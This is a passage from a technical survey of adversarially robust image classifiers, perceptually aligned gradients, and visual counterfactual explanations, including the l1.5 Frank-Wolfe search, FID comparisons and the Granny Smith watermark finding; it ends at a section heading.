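Kaur and colleagues used a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet photographs with normally distributed noise (standard deviation σ = 0.5) added to every pixel value, but never on adversarial examples. They changed each image over 300 steps, keeping it within an l2 distance of 40 from the original. At each step, they used 20 noisy copies of the image to estimate the gradient of the classifier's average output under noise, because that average can't be computed exactly.

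The smoothed network's altered images resembled the target class, much like those from an adversarially trained network and unlike those from an ordinary one. When Kaur and colleagues generated new images, the parts were often right but the whole was not. For example, one picture of a solar dish contained several overlapping dishes. At a noise level of σ = 0.25, the search tended to scatter features of the target class around the image, while at σ = 1 it tended to produce a single coherent object.

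Smoothing also comes with a guarantee. If the two most probable classes have smoothed probabilities p₁ and p₂, the label cannot change within an l2 distance of

(σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.5 and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the distance is about 0.64. That is less than half a brightness step per value, so the guarantee alone would still permit an invisible flip. The training budget of 3 in Santurkar and colleagues' ImageNet network is also tiny, at about two steps per value. Stability over such short distances doesn't explain why a change of length 40 should look like a dog. Robust training must have altered what the classifier responds to well beyond the budget.

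### One strong feature and 10,000 weak ones

Tsipras and colleagues built a toy model in which this happens. The label y is 1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature equals y 95 per cent of the time and −y otherwise. Each of d weak features is normally distributed with mean ηy and variance 1, so on its own it predicts the label only slightly better than chance. They state the model for general d and η, but taking d = 10,000 and η = 0.02 makes the arithmetic easy.

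A single weak feature is right about 51 per cent of the time. The average of all 10,000 weak features still has a mean of 0.02 in the direction of the label, but its standard deviation is only 1/√10,000 = 0.01. The average therefore has the right sign unless it falls more than two standard deviations below its mean, so it is right 97.7 per cent of the time, more often than the strong feature.

If an attacker shifts every weak feature by 0.04 against the label, the mean becomes −0.02, and the average is right only 2.3 per cent of the time. The same shift barely affects the strong feature, since it cannot turn 1 into −1. The table compares three classifiers. The last two columns give the distance to the decision boundary for a typical input, in which the strong feature is right and the weak ones average 0.02.

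| Classifier | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack | l-infinity distance | l2 distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of weak features | 97.7% | 2.3% | 0.02 | 2 |
| Best possible combination | 99.2% | about 10% | 0.027 | 2.2 |
| Strong feature only | 95% | 95% | 1 | 1 |

More data wouldn't help, because the classifier in the middle row is already the most accurate one possible for this problem. Tsipras and colleagues proved that any classifier with at least 1 − δ accuracy without the attack has at most 19δ accuracy under it. A classifier that is 99 per cent accurate without the attack is therefore at most 19 per cent accurate under it.

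Adversarial training makes the classifier drop the weak features. A positive weight w on a weak feature adds 0.02w on average to the evidence for the right label, but the attacker can subtract 0.04w. The weight does net harm, so training sets it to zero, as Tsipras and colleagues proved for a standard type of linear classifier. In this model, training with a budget of only 0.04 makes the classifier stable against any shift below 1, because it no longer uses the weak features.

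The model also explains why robust training makes the change that flips a prediction easier to interpret. A search has to alter the one feature that clearly distinguishes the classes to flip the robust classifier's prediction, whereas it can flip the averaging classifier's by slightly changing 10,000 features that individually mean almost nothing.

Whether the legible change is also larger depends on the distance measure. It is 50 times as large in l-infinity distance, the measure Tsipras and colleagues used in their proof, but only half as large in l2 distance. Many of the experiments with images used l2 budgets, and Classifier B from the earlier example, which multiplied a nearly constant value by 100, is a better model for those. Its fragile feature varies so little that a small l2 change can overwhelm it.

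Tsipras and colleagues tested this account on a linear classifier that separates handwritten 5s from 7s. Ordinary training put weight on pixels that hardly correlated with the label, while adversarial training put none on pixels whose correlation with the label fell below a certain level. Ordinary training also produced a robust classifier when it was given only the most strongly correlated pixels, and with few enough pixels that classifier was more robust than the adversarially trained one. This supports the idea that the choice of features produces the robustness, at least where the features are single pixels.

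### The cost in accuracy and the smallest useful budget

Giving up predictive features should reduce accuracy on unaltered images. In Tsipras and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, it fell from 92.2 per cent to 89.6, 86.5 and 79.6 per cent as the l-infinity training budget rose to 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. Mixing unaltered images into the training at 8/255 raised accuracy on such images to 84.7 per cent but lowered robust accuracy from 41.9 to 37.6 per cent. The effect on accuracy also depends on the amount of training data. With few training images, adversarial training made digit classifiers more accurate, apparently because it stopped them from fitting noise.

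The theorem assumes that the best robust feature is wrong 5 per cent of the time, so it doesn't prove that robust training must reduce accuracy on photographs. People seem to recognise photographs both accurately and robustly, although Tsipras and colleagues point out that networks outperform people on some benchmarks, possibly by using features people ignore. Bunzel's comparison showed that robust ImageNet networks are still less accurate than standard ones.

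A classifier can have aligned gradients with very little loss of accuracy. In *On the Benefits of Models with Perceptually-Aligned Gradients*, Aggarwal, Sinha and colleagues (2020) trained the same type of network on CIFAR-10 with l-infinity budgets from 1/255 to 8/255 and attacked each one with ten steps of projected gradient descent.

| Training budget | Clean accuracy | Under attack at 4/255 | Under attack at 8/255 |
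|---|---|---|---|
| none | 90.9% | 0.01% | 0.00% |
| 1/255 | 91.0% | 34.3% | 4.5% |
| 2/255 | 90.9% | 50.8% | 14.4% |
| 4/255 | 89.8% | 61.3% | 27.3% |
| 8/255 | 87.3% | 74.0% | 47.4% |

Even the network trained against attacks of 1/255, a single brightness step, had gradients that matched the visible object. When Aggarwal and colleagues allowed changes of up to 32/255, attacks on the robust networks often made a cat look like a dog, a frog like a deer or a truck like a car, while attacks on the ordinary network only made the images noisier. These judgements again rest on example pictures.

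The network trained at 1/255 withstood about a third of attacks four times as large as those used in its training, while the ordinary network withstood almost none. A stronger attack would lower these figures, but the trained network is clearly less fragile than an ordinary one, so it goes too far to call the result "alignment without robustness", as is sometimes done. The experiment does show that alignment doesn't require high robust accuracy, as one would expect if robust training mainly changes which features the network uses.

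Training for more robustness can make a network worse at locating objects. Aggarwal and colleagues used networks to draw a box around the bird in photographs, and counted a box as correct if it overlapped the true one well enough. An ordinary ResNet-50 succeeded on 60.4 per cent of the images. Robust training with the smallest budget they tried raised this to 77.9 per cent, but a budget four times as large raised it only to 69.9 per cent.

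### Robustness off the data manifold

The toy model has no images in it, so it cannot explain why the surviving features should look like muzzles. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, look for the reason in the data manifold. At a realistic image, they split small random noise u into a part that runs along the manifold, towards other realistic images, and a part u_off perpendicular to it. They then compare how much each disturbs the classifier's output f for one class:

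ρ = E[(f(x + u_off) − f(x))²] / E[(f(x + u) − f(x))²]

A classifier is off-manifold robust if ρ is small, meaning that the perpendicular part causes little of the disturbance.

Their first theorem connects this ratio to the gradient. For very small noise, the output changes by the gradient multiplied by the noise. The average squared change is therefore the noise variance times the squared length of the gradient, and for perpendicular noise only the perpendicular part of the gradient counts. The variance cancels, which leaves

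ρ = |perpendicular part of the gradient|² / |gradient|²

The two cat-and-dog classifiers from the earlier example illustrate the extremes of ρ. Real animals vary almost only in the first value, so the manifold runs along the first axis. Classifier A's gradient is (1, 0), so ρ = 0, and classifier B's is (1, 100), so ρ = 10,000/10,001.

The theorem is close to a restatement, since both sides measure the same thing. It doesn't explain why robust training should lower ρ, or why a gradient along the manifold should look like part of a dog.

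On the second point, Srinivas and colleagues consider the Bayes-optimal classifier, which knows exactly how probable every image is for each class. If the classes are equally common, it computes

p(dog | x) = p(x | dog) / (p(x | cat) + p(x | dog) + …)

Every term in the ratio is zero away from the manifold, which leaves the ratio undefined, so they use a slightly noisy version of the data that has nonzero probability everywhere. They also divide each image into a signal, which carries information about the label, and a distractor, which has the same distribution in every class. For example, grass is a distractor if it is equally common behind cats and dogs. Roughly speaking, the distractor's probability is a common factor in the ratio's numerator and denominator, so it cancels. Their second theorem therefore states that the gradient of a Bayes-optimal classifier lies entirely in the signal.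 They conjecture that gradients look right to people exactly when they lie entirely in the signal.

The toy model is a problem for that conjecture. All 10,001 of its features carry information, so all of them are signal, and the best possible classifier satisfies the theorem. Yet about two thirds of the squared length of that classifier's gradient lies in the weak features, and an attack on those features cuts the classifier's accuracy to about 10 per cent. A Bayes-optimal classifier therefore has legible gradients only if the features that predict the label are also the ones people see. Ilyas and colleagues' relabelling experiment suggests that this is only partly true of photographs. Srinivas and colleagues mention a different limit. With many varied classes, the background may itself predict the label, and then the image contains no distractor for the gradient to leave out.

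Srinivas and colleagues have a better argument for why robust training would lower ρ. One training method adds a penalty on the squared length of the gradient. The penalty treats all directions alike, but the classifier needs some sensitivity along the manifold to tell cats from dogs, and none perpendicular to it, where there are no training images. Removing the perpendicular part of the gradient first therefore reduces the penalty with the least harm to classification. This is provable for linear classifiers, since penalising the weights confines them to directions in which the data vary, but for deep networks Srinivas and colleagues rely on experiments.

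In one experiment, researchers trained versions of ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, on CIFAR-10 with several robustness methods at many strengths, and used an autoencoder to estimate the directions of the data manifold. With little or no robust training, the networks were more sensitive to noise off the manifold than along it. As robust training became stronger, sensitivity off the manifold fell steadily while sensitivity along it hardly changed. At still higher strengths, sensitivity along the manifold also fell, and accuracy dropped steeply.

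To measure alignment, Srinivas and colleagues compared each network's gradient with one from a diffusion model, which estimates the direction in which an image becomes more typical of its class. Similarity rose with robustness, peaked at an intermediate strength and then declined. They distinguish weak robustness, "Bayes-aligned" robustness around the peak, and excessive robustness, where the classifier starts to ignore real differences between classes. They found the same rise on ImageNet, and both the rise and the decline on a version with 64-by-64-pixel images. Aggarwal and colleagues' results with birds also fit an optimum at intermediate robustness.

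In another test, the researchers added the letter "A" to images of handwritten digits as a distractor. An ordinary network was less sensitive to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and an adversarially trained one was much less sensitive still. This is the most direct evidence for the role of the signal, because the researchers knew which pixels were irrelevant. The comparison with a diffusion model is less direct, because a diffusion model has to learn about backgrounds as well as dogs, and another network judged the similarity. The peak therefore shows where classifier gradients look most like a generator's, and people may not prefer the same gradients.

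### Training for alignment directly

If robust training works by redirecting gradients, then redirecting them by other means should make a classifier robust. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2023), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, tested this by adding a term to the ordinary training loss:

L = cross-entropy + λ · Σ over classes c of [1 − cos(∇f_c(x), g(x, c))]

Here ∇f_c(x) is the gradient of the score for class c, and g(x, c) is a direction that should make the image look more like class c. The cosine is 1 when the two vectors point the same way, whatever their lengths. Training uses only unaltered images, so any robustness cannot come from training on adversarial examples.

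It is difficult to find g without taking it from a robust classifier. The simplest choices point from the image to an arbitrary photograph in the target class, to the nearest photograph in the class, or to the average of all photographs in the class. The most elaborate choice uses a diffusion model. It takes the direction that makes a noisy image more typical of class c and subtracts the direction that makes it more typical of images in general. By Bayes' rule, the difference is the direction that makes class c more probable.

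The table gives results on CIFAR-10 for ResNet-18 and for a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. Robust accuracy is accuracy under AutoAttack, with perturbations of at most 0.5 in l2 distance or 8/255 in l-infinity distance.

| Network and training | Clean | Robust, l2 | Robust, l-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ordinary | 93.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
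| ResNet-18, aligned to one photograph | 79.5% | 46.6% | 13.5% |
| ResNet-18, aligned to diffusion model | 78.6% | 55.4% | 24.0% |
| ResNet-18, adversarial (l2) | 86.8% | 60.8% | 19.6% |
| ResNet-18, adversarial (l-infinity) | 82.5% | 56.6% | 37.6% |
| Transformer, ordinary | 80.5% | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| Transformer, aligned to one photograph | 78.1% | 15.5% | 0.2% |
| Transformer, aligned to diffusion model | 85.8% | 61.0% | 22.1% |
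| Transformer, adversarial (l2) | 72.8% | 43.0% | 8.1% |

Aligning the classifiers' gradients with the diffusion model's directions made them more robust. ResNet-18 came fairly close to adversarial training against l2 attacks, and the transformer did much better than its adversarially trained counterpart. On STL, which has only 5,000 training images, the method reached 66.0 per cent robust accuracy against l2 attacks, compared with 46.0 per cent for adversarial training. Larger values of λ made the networks more robust and their gradients look more meaningful.

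It is less clear that robustness improves because the gradients are perceptually meaningful. Pointing every gradient for "dog" at one arbitrary photograph of a dog captures little of what makes something look like a dog, yet it raised ResNet-18's accuracy under attack from 0 to 46.6 per cent. Any target that varies smoothly from image to image might discourage the erratic gradients that attacks exploit. The transformer gained far less from this crude target than from the diffusion model, so the quality of the directions matters for some networks. ResNet-18 also lost 15 percentage points of clean accuracy, more than under adversarial training.

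A classifier trained this way learns part of what a dog looks like from a diffusion model, which matters when its gradients are used as explanations. The gradients still describe how the classifier itself responds to changes in the picture, unlike changes a diffusion model makes when cleaning up the picture afterwards. But retraining, including adversarial training, produces a new classifier, and its gradients don't explain the original classifier.

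### Recent evidence and the choice of gradient

Later work has mostly confirmed the link in other settings. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) reports that robust versions of CLIP give more interpretable measures of how similar two images look. In *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026) found that the more robust a face classifier is, the more easily attackers can generally reconstruct recognisable faces from its training set. Their attack searches inside a GAN, which partly explains why the faces look realistic. Methods for explaining classifiers, including Zaher and colleagues' perceptual distance, now use robust networks specifically for their gradients.

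Alignment has limits even in the most robust networks. Salvatore and colleagues got recognisable pictures from noise only for the few classes with low-dimensional confident sets. Starting from a photograph or a blurry average of a class, as Tsipras and Santurkar did, is easier because the starting image already contains much of the structure. The robust classifiers that Reznik and colleagues tested agreed with people's choices less often than people agreed with each other. A gradient can add a recognisable muzzle even if the classifier gives muzzles more or less weight than people would.

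A legible gradient can also mislead if it is the gradient of the wrong quantity. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching*, a 2026 paper on image generation, cites a result by Srinivas and Fleuret that anyone can change an ordinary classifier's gradients arbitrarily without affecting its accuracy. This is possible for the gradients of class scores because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. Suppose a classifier gives scores of 2 for "cat" and 1 for "dog", and we add ten times the brightness of the top-left pixel to both. Every probability stays the same for every image, but the gradient of the "dog" score is now concentrated mainly on that pixel.

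The same paper recommends robust classifiers partly because their gradients resist such manipulation. They can't resist it in this example, because the added term cancels out of the training loss and adversarial training therefore has no effect on it. The choice of which quantity to follow also matters in practice. Kaur and colleagues got better-looking images by raising the target's score than by raising its probability, but a rising "dog" score doesn't change the prediction if the "cat" score rises just as fast. To explain why the classifier chose "cat" over "dog", the search should follow the difference between the two scores, even if the resulting picture is less attractive.

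## Counterfactual images made directly from a robust classifier

Because a robust classifier's gradient tends to add recognisable features, a search in pixel space can produce a legible counterfactual without a generative model. Augustin, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability*, start from a photograph x, a target class t and a perturbation budget ε, and look for the permitted image to which the classifier gives the highest probability of t:

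max over x′ of log p(t | x′), such that d(x, x′) ≤ ε

Every pixel value of x′ must also stay between 0 and 1. To turn a cougar into a cheetah, a program computes the gradient of the log-probability of "cheetah", changes the photograph slightly in that direction, keeps the result within the budget, and repeats for a fixed number of steps. It can do this from several random starting points and keep the best result. The viewer sees the original, the altered image and a difference map showing how much each pixel changed.

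In *Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space* (2022), Boreiko, Augustin and colleagues prefer to set a limit on how much the image can change rather than use Wachter and colleagues' weighted sum, because the weight λ has no direct interpretation. They recommend letting the viewer vary the limit, since a subtle change is enough for some photographs while others need a new colour or shape.

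Like other searches with a fixed budget, this one can go well past the decision boundary, so the image may contain more changes than were needed to flip the classifier's prediction.

### Training on unrelated images as well

Augustin and colleagues avoided a generator because they wanted the classifier itself to learn which changes are meaningful. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) gives a related reason. A generative model can make it hard to tell whether a picture reflects the classifier's decision boundary, the generator's prior or artefacts of the search.

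Without a generator, the counterfactual image depends on the classifier's gradients. When Augustin and colleagues ran the search on an ordinary classifier, the classifier immediately became very confident in whichever class they targeted, but the image gained only fine-grained noise.

Adversarial training makes the features of the target class appear, but adversarially trained classifiers are still overconfident on images unlike their training data. A search can exploit this by raising the target's probability before any of its features are visible. Augustin and colleagues therefore added a second term to the training loss, in a procedure they call RATIO:

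E over training images of [max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε₁ of L(x + δ, y)] + λ · E over unrelated images of [max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε₂ of L(z + δ, uniform)]

The first term is ordinary adversarial training. In the second, z is an image from a large general collection, and the loss is smallest when the classifier spreads its probability evenly over all classes, even after the worst permitted change to z. With ten classes, each should get 10 per cent.

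The table gives results for CIFAR-10. The last column is the average probability of the top class on images from other datasets, where lower is better.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack, l2 budget 0.5 | Confidence on unrelated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.2% | 0.0% | 62.0% |
| Adversarial, budget 0.5 | 90.8% | 70.4% | 55.8% |
| Adversarial, budget 0.25 | 94.0% | 65.0% | 55.2% |
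| RATIO, budget 0.25 | 93.5% | 70.5% | 33.9% |

RATIO with a budget of 0.25 is as robust as adversarial training with twice the budget, and it loses less accuracy. On CIFAR-10 photographs, the two methods produced counterfactuals of similar quality. Counterfactual cats had pointed ears, cars had wheels and deer had antlers, and features of the target class began to appear at an l2 budget of only 1. RATIO's advantage was clearer when the search started from unrelated images, where its confidence usually rose only as features of the target class appeared. Averaged over these images, the adversarially trained classifiers became very confident after much smaller changes than those trained with RATIO. Augustin and colleagues measured confidence but judged the quality of the pictures by eye, and they included random selections to avoid choosing only the best.

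They also showed failures. Viewers could often learn little from the changes between "car" and "truck", even as the classifier's confidence went from 0 to 1. On larger photographs from Restricted ImageNet, the new features often lay on top of the old image like a transparent layer, and some pictures contained several separate dog heads. They blamed the l2 distance, which favours many small changes, and suggested replacing it with a more localised measure.

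### Why l2 changes spill into the background

Boreiko and colleagues took up that suggestion. They found that l2 changes on ImageNet typically spread over the whole picture, while l1 changes gave single pixels unnatural, extreme colours. As a compromise, they proposed the l1.5 distance, computed by raising each change to the power 1.5, adding up the results and raising the sum to the power 2/3.

The solution to a linear version of the problem explains the difference. Suppose the target's log-probability rises by wᵢ for each unit of change in value i. For p above 1, and ignoring the limits on brightness, the best change within an lp budget is proportional to

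|wᵢ|^(1/(p − 1))

For l2 the exponent is 1, so a value with five times the gradient changes five times as much. For l1.5 the exponent is 2, so it changes 25 times as much. As p approaches 1, the exponent grows without limit, and the whole budget goes to the values with the steepest gradients.

If an object covers a fifth of a picture and its gradients are five times as steep as the background's, an l2 search still puts 44 per cent of the total change on the background, because the background has four times as many values. With l1.5, the share drops to 14 per cent. An l1 search would not change the background, but it would push the value with the steepest gradient to pure black or white (or full colour), then the next steepest, and so on, which produces the coloured specks.

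Boreiko and colleagues used budgets of 400 for l1, 50 for l1.5 and 12 for l2. The l1.5 images had an average l2 size of 11.0, so the comparison with l2 is reasonably fair. The l1.5 budget allows a larger visible patch than the l2 budget, but only weaker changes across the whole image. In a 224 by 224 image, it allows about 2,150 values to change by 0.3, compared with 1,600 for l2. If every value changes equally, it allows about 4.5 brightness steps per value, compared with about 8 for l2.

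### The Frank-Wolfe search

Projected gradient descent needs a quick way to find the nearest permitted image whenever a step leaves the budget, and no efficient method exists for l1.5. Boreiko and colleagues therefore adapted the Frank-Wolfe algorithm, which never leaves the budget. At each step it pretends that the log-probability is linear around the current image xₖ, finds the best permitted image sₖ under that assumption, and moves part of the way towards it:

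xₖ₊₁ = (1 − γ) · xₖ + γ · sₖ

The set of images within the budget is convex, so a weighted average of two permitted images is also permitted. The algorithm finds sₖ with the formula above, but stops each value when it reaches 0 or 1. Earlier versions ignored those limits and clipped the image afterwards, which gave slightly worse results.

The fraction γ is M/(2 + √k) at step k. M starts at 2, and the algorithm cuts it by a quarter whenever progress stalls, so at step 49 the search moves at most two ninths of the way to sₖ. With this schedule, the step size doesn't have to be tuned for each classifier. Over the 75 steps used for the pictures, it reached a higher average log-probability than any of the fixed schedules in the comparison.

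Boreiko and colleagues mainly used an adversarially trained ResNet-50, which they fine-tuned briefly against l1 and l-infinity changes. It classified 57.5 per cent of clean ImageNet photographs correctly, compared with 76.0 per cent for an ordinary ResNet-50.

### Measuring realism

To compare the images, Boreiko and colleagues used the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), a distance between the feature statistics of two sets of images. *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017) introduced it as a more consistent measure than the Inception Score. A program runs both sets through Inception-V3, an ImageNet classifier, and records 2,048 feature values for each image from the layer just before the class scores. It then computes

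FID = |μ₁ − μ₂|² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

where μ lists the features' averages in each set, Σ records how the features vary individually and together, and Tr adds up a matrix's diagonal entries. With only one feature, FID is the squared difference between the averages plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. If the feature averages 2 in real images and 2.5 in altered ones, with standard deviations of 1 and 1.2, FID is 0.25 + 0.04 = 0.29. Lower is better.

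A method that barely changes realistic photographs would score very well. Boreiko and colleagues therefore also started from images outside the ImageNet distribution, which must change substantially to resemble ordinary photographs.

| Classifier | Distance | FID from test photographs | FID from unusual images | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | l1.5 | 9.4 | 50.3 | 29.8 |
| Ordinary | l2 | 20.0 | 60.3 | 40.1 |
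| Adversarially trained (l2) | l1.5 | 8.4 | 24.3 | 16.4 |
| Adversarially trained (l2) | l2 | 8.4 | 22.8 | 15.6 |
| The same, fine-tuned | l1 | 9.6 | 35.7 | 22.6 |
| The same, fine-tuned | l1.5 | 6.9 | 22.6 | 14.8 |
| The same, fine-tuned | l2 | 7.9 | 23.1 | 15.5 |

On test photographs, the ordinary classifier's l1.5 images show no features of the target class but score nearly as well as the adversarially trained classifier's. The difference between the two classifiers shows up on the unusual images. Robust training matters more here than the choice between l1.5 and l2. The l1.5 images score better than the l2 images for the ordinary classifier, but only after fine-tuning for the adversarially trained one. On CIFAR-10, a classifier trained with RATIO scored 19.5 with l1.5 and 19.1 with l2.

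The small gap between 14.8 and 15.5 is weak evidence in any case. In *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance*, Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2022) lowered FID by roughly 10 per cent just by selecting generated images whose predicted ImageNet classes occurred as often as in real photographs, though the selected images did not look clearly better. Counterfactual searches optimise ImageNet class probabilities directly, so the same effect may account for some of their score.

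High robust accuracy doesn't guarantee good counterfactual images. In Boreiko and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, the classifier with the highest accuracy under l2 attack (81.7 per cent) produced images with an average FID of 34.9 for l2 changes, far worse than those from the slightly less robust RATIO classifier. A classifier trained only with random noise reached 71.4 per cent accuracy under attack, but its altered images showed few features of the target class.

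### What 18 viewers thought

Boreiko and colleagues also showed the three kinds of image to 18 machine learning researchers who did not work on visual counterfactuals. For each of 94 cases, participants marked which versions looked realistic, which added meaningful features of the target class, and which had subtle but understandable changes.

| Distance | Realistic | Meaningful | Subtle |
|---|---|---|---|
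| l1 | 23.5% | 37.5% | 34.7% |
| l1.5 | 38.2% | 63.1% | 49.1% |
| l2 | 33.8% | 64.0% | 41.5% |

The l1.5 images scored higher than the l2 images on realism (p = 0.02) and subtlety (p = 0.00005), and about the same on meaningful features. The tests appear to treat every judgement as independent, although the same people and images recur, so the realism result in particular is less certain than its p-value suggests. Even the best method's images were judged realistic less than 40 per cent of the time. Some failures occurred because the change required was too large for the budget, such as turning a paddle into a bearskin hat.

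A comparison with hand-drawn object outlines gives only modest support to the claim about backgrounds. For 2,048 ImageNet photographs with one object each, Boreiko and colleagues measured how closely the pixels that made up 95 per cent of the change matched the object. The overlap score, which is 1 for a perfect match, was 0.05 for l1, 0.38 for l1.5 and 0.35 for l2. The l1 score was low because the changes, though mostly on the object, covered too little of it.

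### The Granny Smith watermark

The strongest case for these images is an example from Boreiko and colleagues, who altered a photograph of a bell pepper towards "Granny Smith", a class of green apples. The classifier's confidence in the new label reached 94 per cent, but the image looked wrong because it had gained marks that looked like text. Other photographs altered towards the same class gained similar marks.

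Almost no Granny Smith training photographs contain text in the scene, but Boreiko and colleagues found watermarks on 90 of the 1,300, including 53 from the picture agency iStockphoto. They suspected that the classifier had learned to treat the iStockphoto watermark as evidence of an apple. If so, adding the watermark to unrelated photographs should make the classifier mislabel more of them as Granny Smiths, and ordinary classifiers trained on the same photographs might make the same mistake.

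They added a simulated iStockphoto watermark to the test photographs and ran three classifiers on them. One was EfficientNet-B7, a much more accurate network also trained on a large private image collection. Precision is the share of images labelled "Granny Smith" that show one, and recall is the share of Granny Smith photographs that get the label. Each cell gives the figure without and then with the watermark.

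| Classifier | Accuracy, all classes | Granny Smith precision | Granny Smith recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 | 57.5% → 50.4% | 61.1% → 43.8% | 73.3% → 70.0% |
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 76.0% → 62.3% | 90.3% → 53.2% | 93.3% → 83.3% |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 86.6% → 84.1% | 90.3% → 68.3% | 93.3% → 93.3% |

Precision fell sharply for all three, as expected. For the bell pepper, the watermark alone made the robust classifier predict "Granny Smith" with 65 per cent confidence.

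The percentages make the effect look larger than it is. They are consistent with a test set of 30 photographs per class. If so, the number of images wrongly labelled Granny Smith rose from 14 to 27 for the robust classifier, from 3 to 22 for the ordinary ResNet-50 and from 3 to 13 for EfficientNet-B7. Those would be only a few of some 30,000 images, so the watermark seldom decides the label by itself. The watermark also lowered overall accuracy, partly because its lines resemble bows and safety pins. A second watermark with no link to apples would have been a useful control.

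Other work makes the finding more plausible. *Mark My Words* (Bykov, Müller and Höhne, 2023) added random watermarks in four scripts to photographs and measured the responses of 20 ordinary ImageNet networks. Chinese characters had by far the largest effect, including on classes with no natural connection to text, such as "broom" and "apron". The classes that responded most to Latin letters included "web site" and "book jacket", where text is a sensible clue. This suggests that the apple problem involves one particular watermark more than lettering in general. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues, 2022) searched ImageNet systematically for such misleading features and confirmed them by showing that the feature alone could trigger the class.

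Boreiko and colleagues found two more suspicious features in the same way. Altering a photograph of a coral reef towards "tiger shark" produced a shark, but altering it towards "white shark" produced a grid. Many training photographs of white sharks include the bars of a diver's cage. Images altered towards "tench", a fish that anglers often hold up in photographs, gained human fingers and sometimes faces. The l2 images also showed these features, but the l1 images did not. A heatmap over the original reef photograph could not have shown the cage, because there is no cage in the photograph.

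### Whether people see the new class

Augustin and colleagues count an altered image as adversarial only if a perfect judge would still assign it to the original class. They argue that images made from robust classifiers stop being adversarial at large l2 budgets, because the true class has changed or become ambiguous. The altered bell pepper photograph is an exception. A bell pepper with faint lettering on it is presumably still a bell pepper, so the photograph is an adversarial example, but it led to a correct diagnosis.

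In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) tested how people categorize altered photographs. They took photographs from nine categories, such as dog, frog and crab, and altered them using versions of ResNet-50 with different amounts of robust training. The 119 participants saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and then chose one of the nine categories.

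Changes made with the ordinary network had almost no effect on people's answers, while those made with a network trained at an l2 budget of 3 had a large effect. When the changes were optimised only to move the image away from its original class, about 90 per cent of answers no longer named that class at a budget of 30. When they were optimised towards a particular category, people chose that category 60 per cent of the time, compared with about 11 per cent by chance. Blending in a real photograph of the target category within the same budget had no such effect. Two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart, so the altered images were still fairly close to their originals.

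This is good evidence that robust networks can find changes that alter the true label, but a budget of 30 is large. In Gaziv and colleagues' experiment, the targeted effect passed 10 per cent only at a budget of about 9, and people needed roughly twice as large a change as a similar robust network did. The changes in Boreiko and colleagues' ImageNet pictures have an l2 size of 11 or 12, so many of the pictures may still show the original class to most people, although turning a cougar into a cheetah should take a smaller change than turning a dog into a crab. Boreiko and colleagues asked viewers whether features of the target had appeared, so we don't know which animal the viewers thought they saw.

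For very small images, even standard attack budgets may change the correct label. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) reports that people often misclassify attacked CIFAR-10 images, so the original label no longer matches what people see. Robustness tests may therefore count some correct predictions as errors.

*Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) studies the opposite case, using altered images that a network still treats as equivalent. People classified these images better when they came from an l2-robust network than from its ordinary counterpart. Robust networks thus seem closer to people both in the changes they respond to and in those they ignore.

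Robust classifiers can come closer to human perception without matching it. Reznik and colleagues used four robust classifiers to make their images on which pairs of classifiers disagree. On the images made with each classifier as one of the pair, that classifier matched people's choices only 48.6 to 51.3 per cent of the time, while the majority view of other participants predicted those choices at least 85 per cent of the time. Because the two classifiers in a pair always disagreed, their scores had to average 50 per cent, but a classifier that judged as people do could have scored far higher than the others, and none did. A robust classifier's high confidence that an image shows a cheetah therefore doesn't prove that people will see one, particularly if the image is far from any photograph.

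### Which classifier the picture explains

The main objection to the method is that it explains a robust classifier with 57.5 per cent accuracy, when the classifier in use is probably an ordinary one. *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion* (Luu, Le and colleagues, 2025) describes explaining ordinary classifiers without using a robust model as one of the field's key challenges.

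One answer is to deploy the robust classifier itself. On Restricted ImageNet, Augustin and colleagues' preferred version was nearly as accurate as a classifier with ordinary training (95.5 against 96.6 per cent). On the full ImageNet, the four robust classifiers that Reznik and colleagues tested had clean accuracies of 71.0 to 79.7 per cent, so the best of them are more accurate than Boreiko and colleagues' ordinary ResNet-50. However, they are less accurate than the best ordinary networks, and they were trained against l-infinity changes. In Boreiko and colleagues' tests, a classifier trained that way gave noticeably worse pictures, with an average FID of 23.8 for l1.5 changes, until an extra epoch of fine-tuning against l1 and l-infinity changes lowered it to 15.1. Newer classifiers might need similar fine-tuning.

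Another answer is that the findings can carry over, as the watermark did. It probably carried over because the classifiers were trained on the same photographs, and reliance on a feature learned from the training data is likely to appear in many networks. But a robust classifier doesn't use many of the faint patterns that an ordinary one uses, so its pictures cannot show those patterns. It may also rely on a visible feature that the ordinary classifier hardly uses.

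A picture from the robust classifier is therefore best treated as a hypothesis about the ordinary classifier. If the picture shows a watermark, anyone can test the hypothesis by pasting the watermark onto thousands of photographs and counting the ordinary classifier's new mistakes. The test is much harder if the picture shows slightly coarser fur or a rounder muzzle, because these features are harder to add to other photographs.

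## Borrowing a robust classifier to explain an ordinary one

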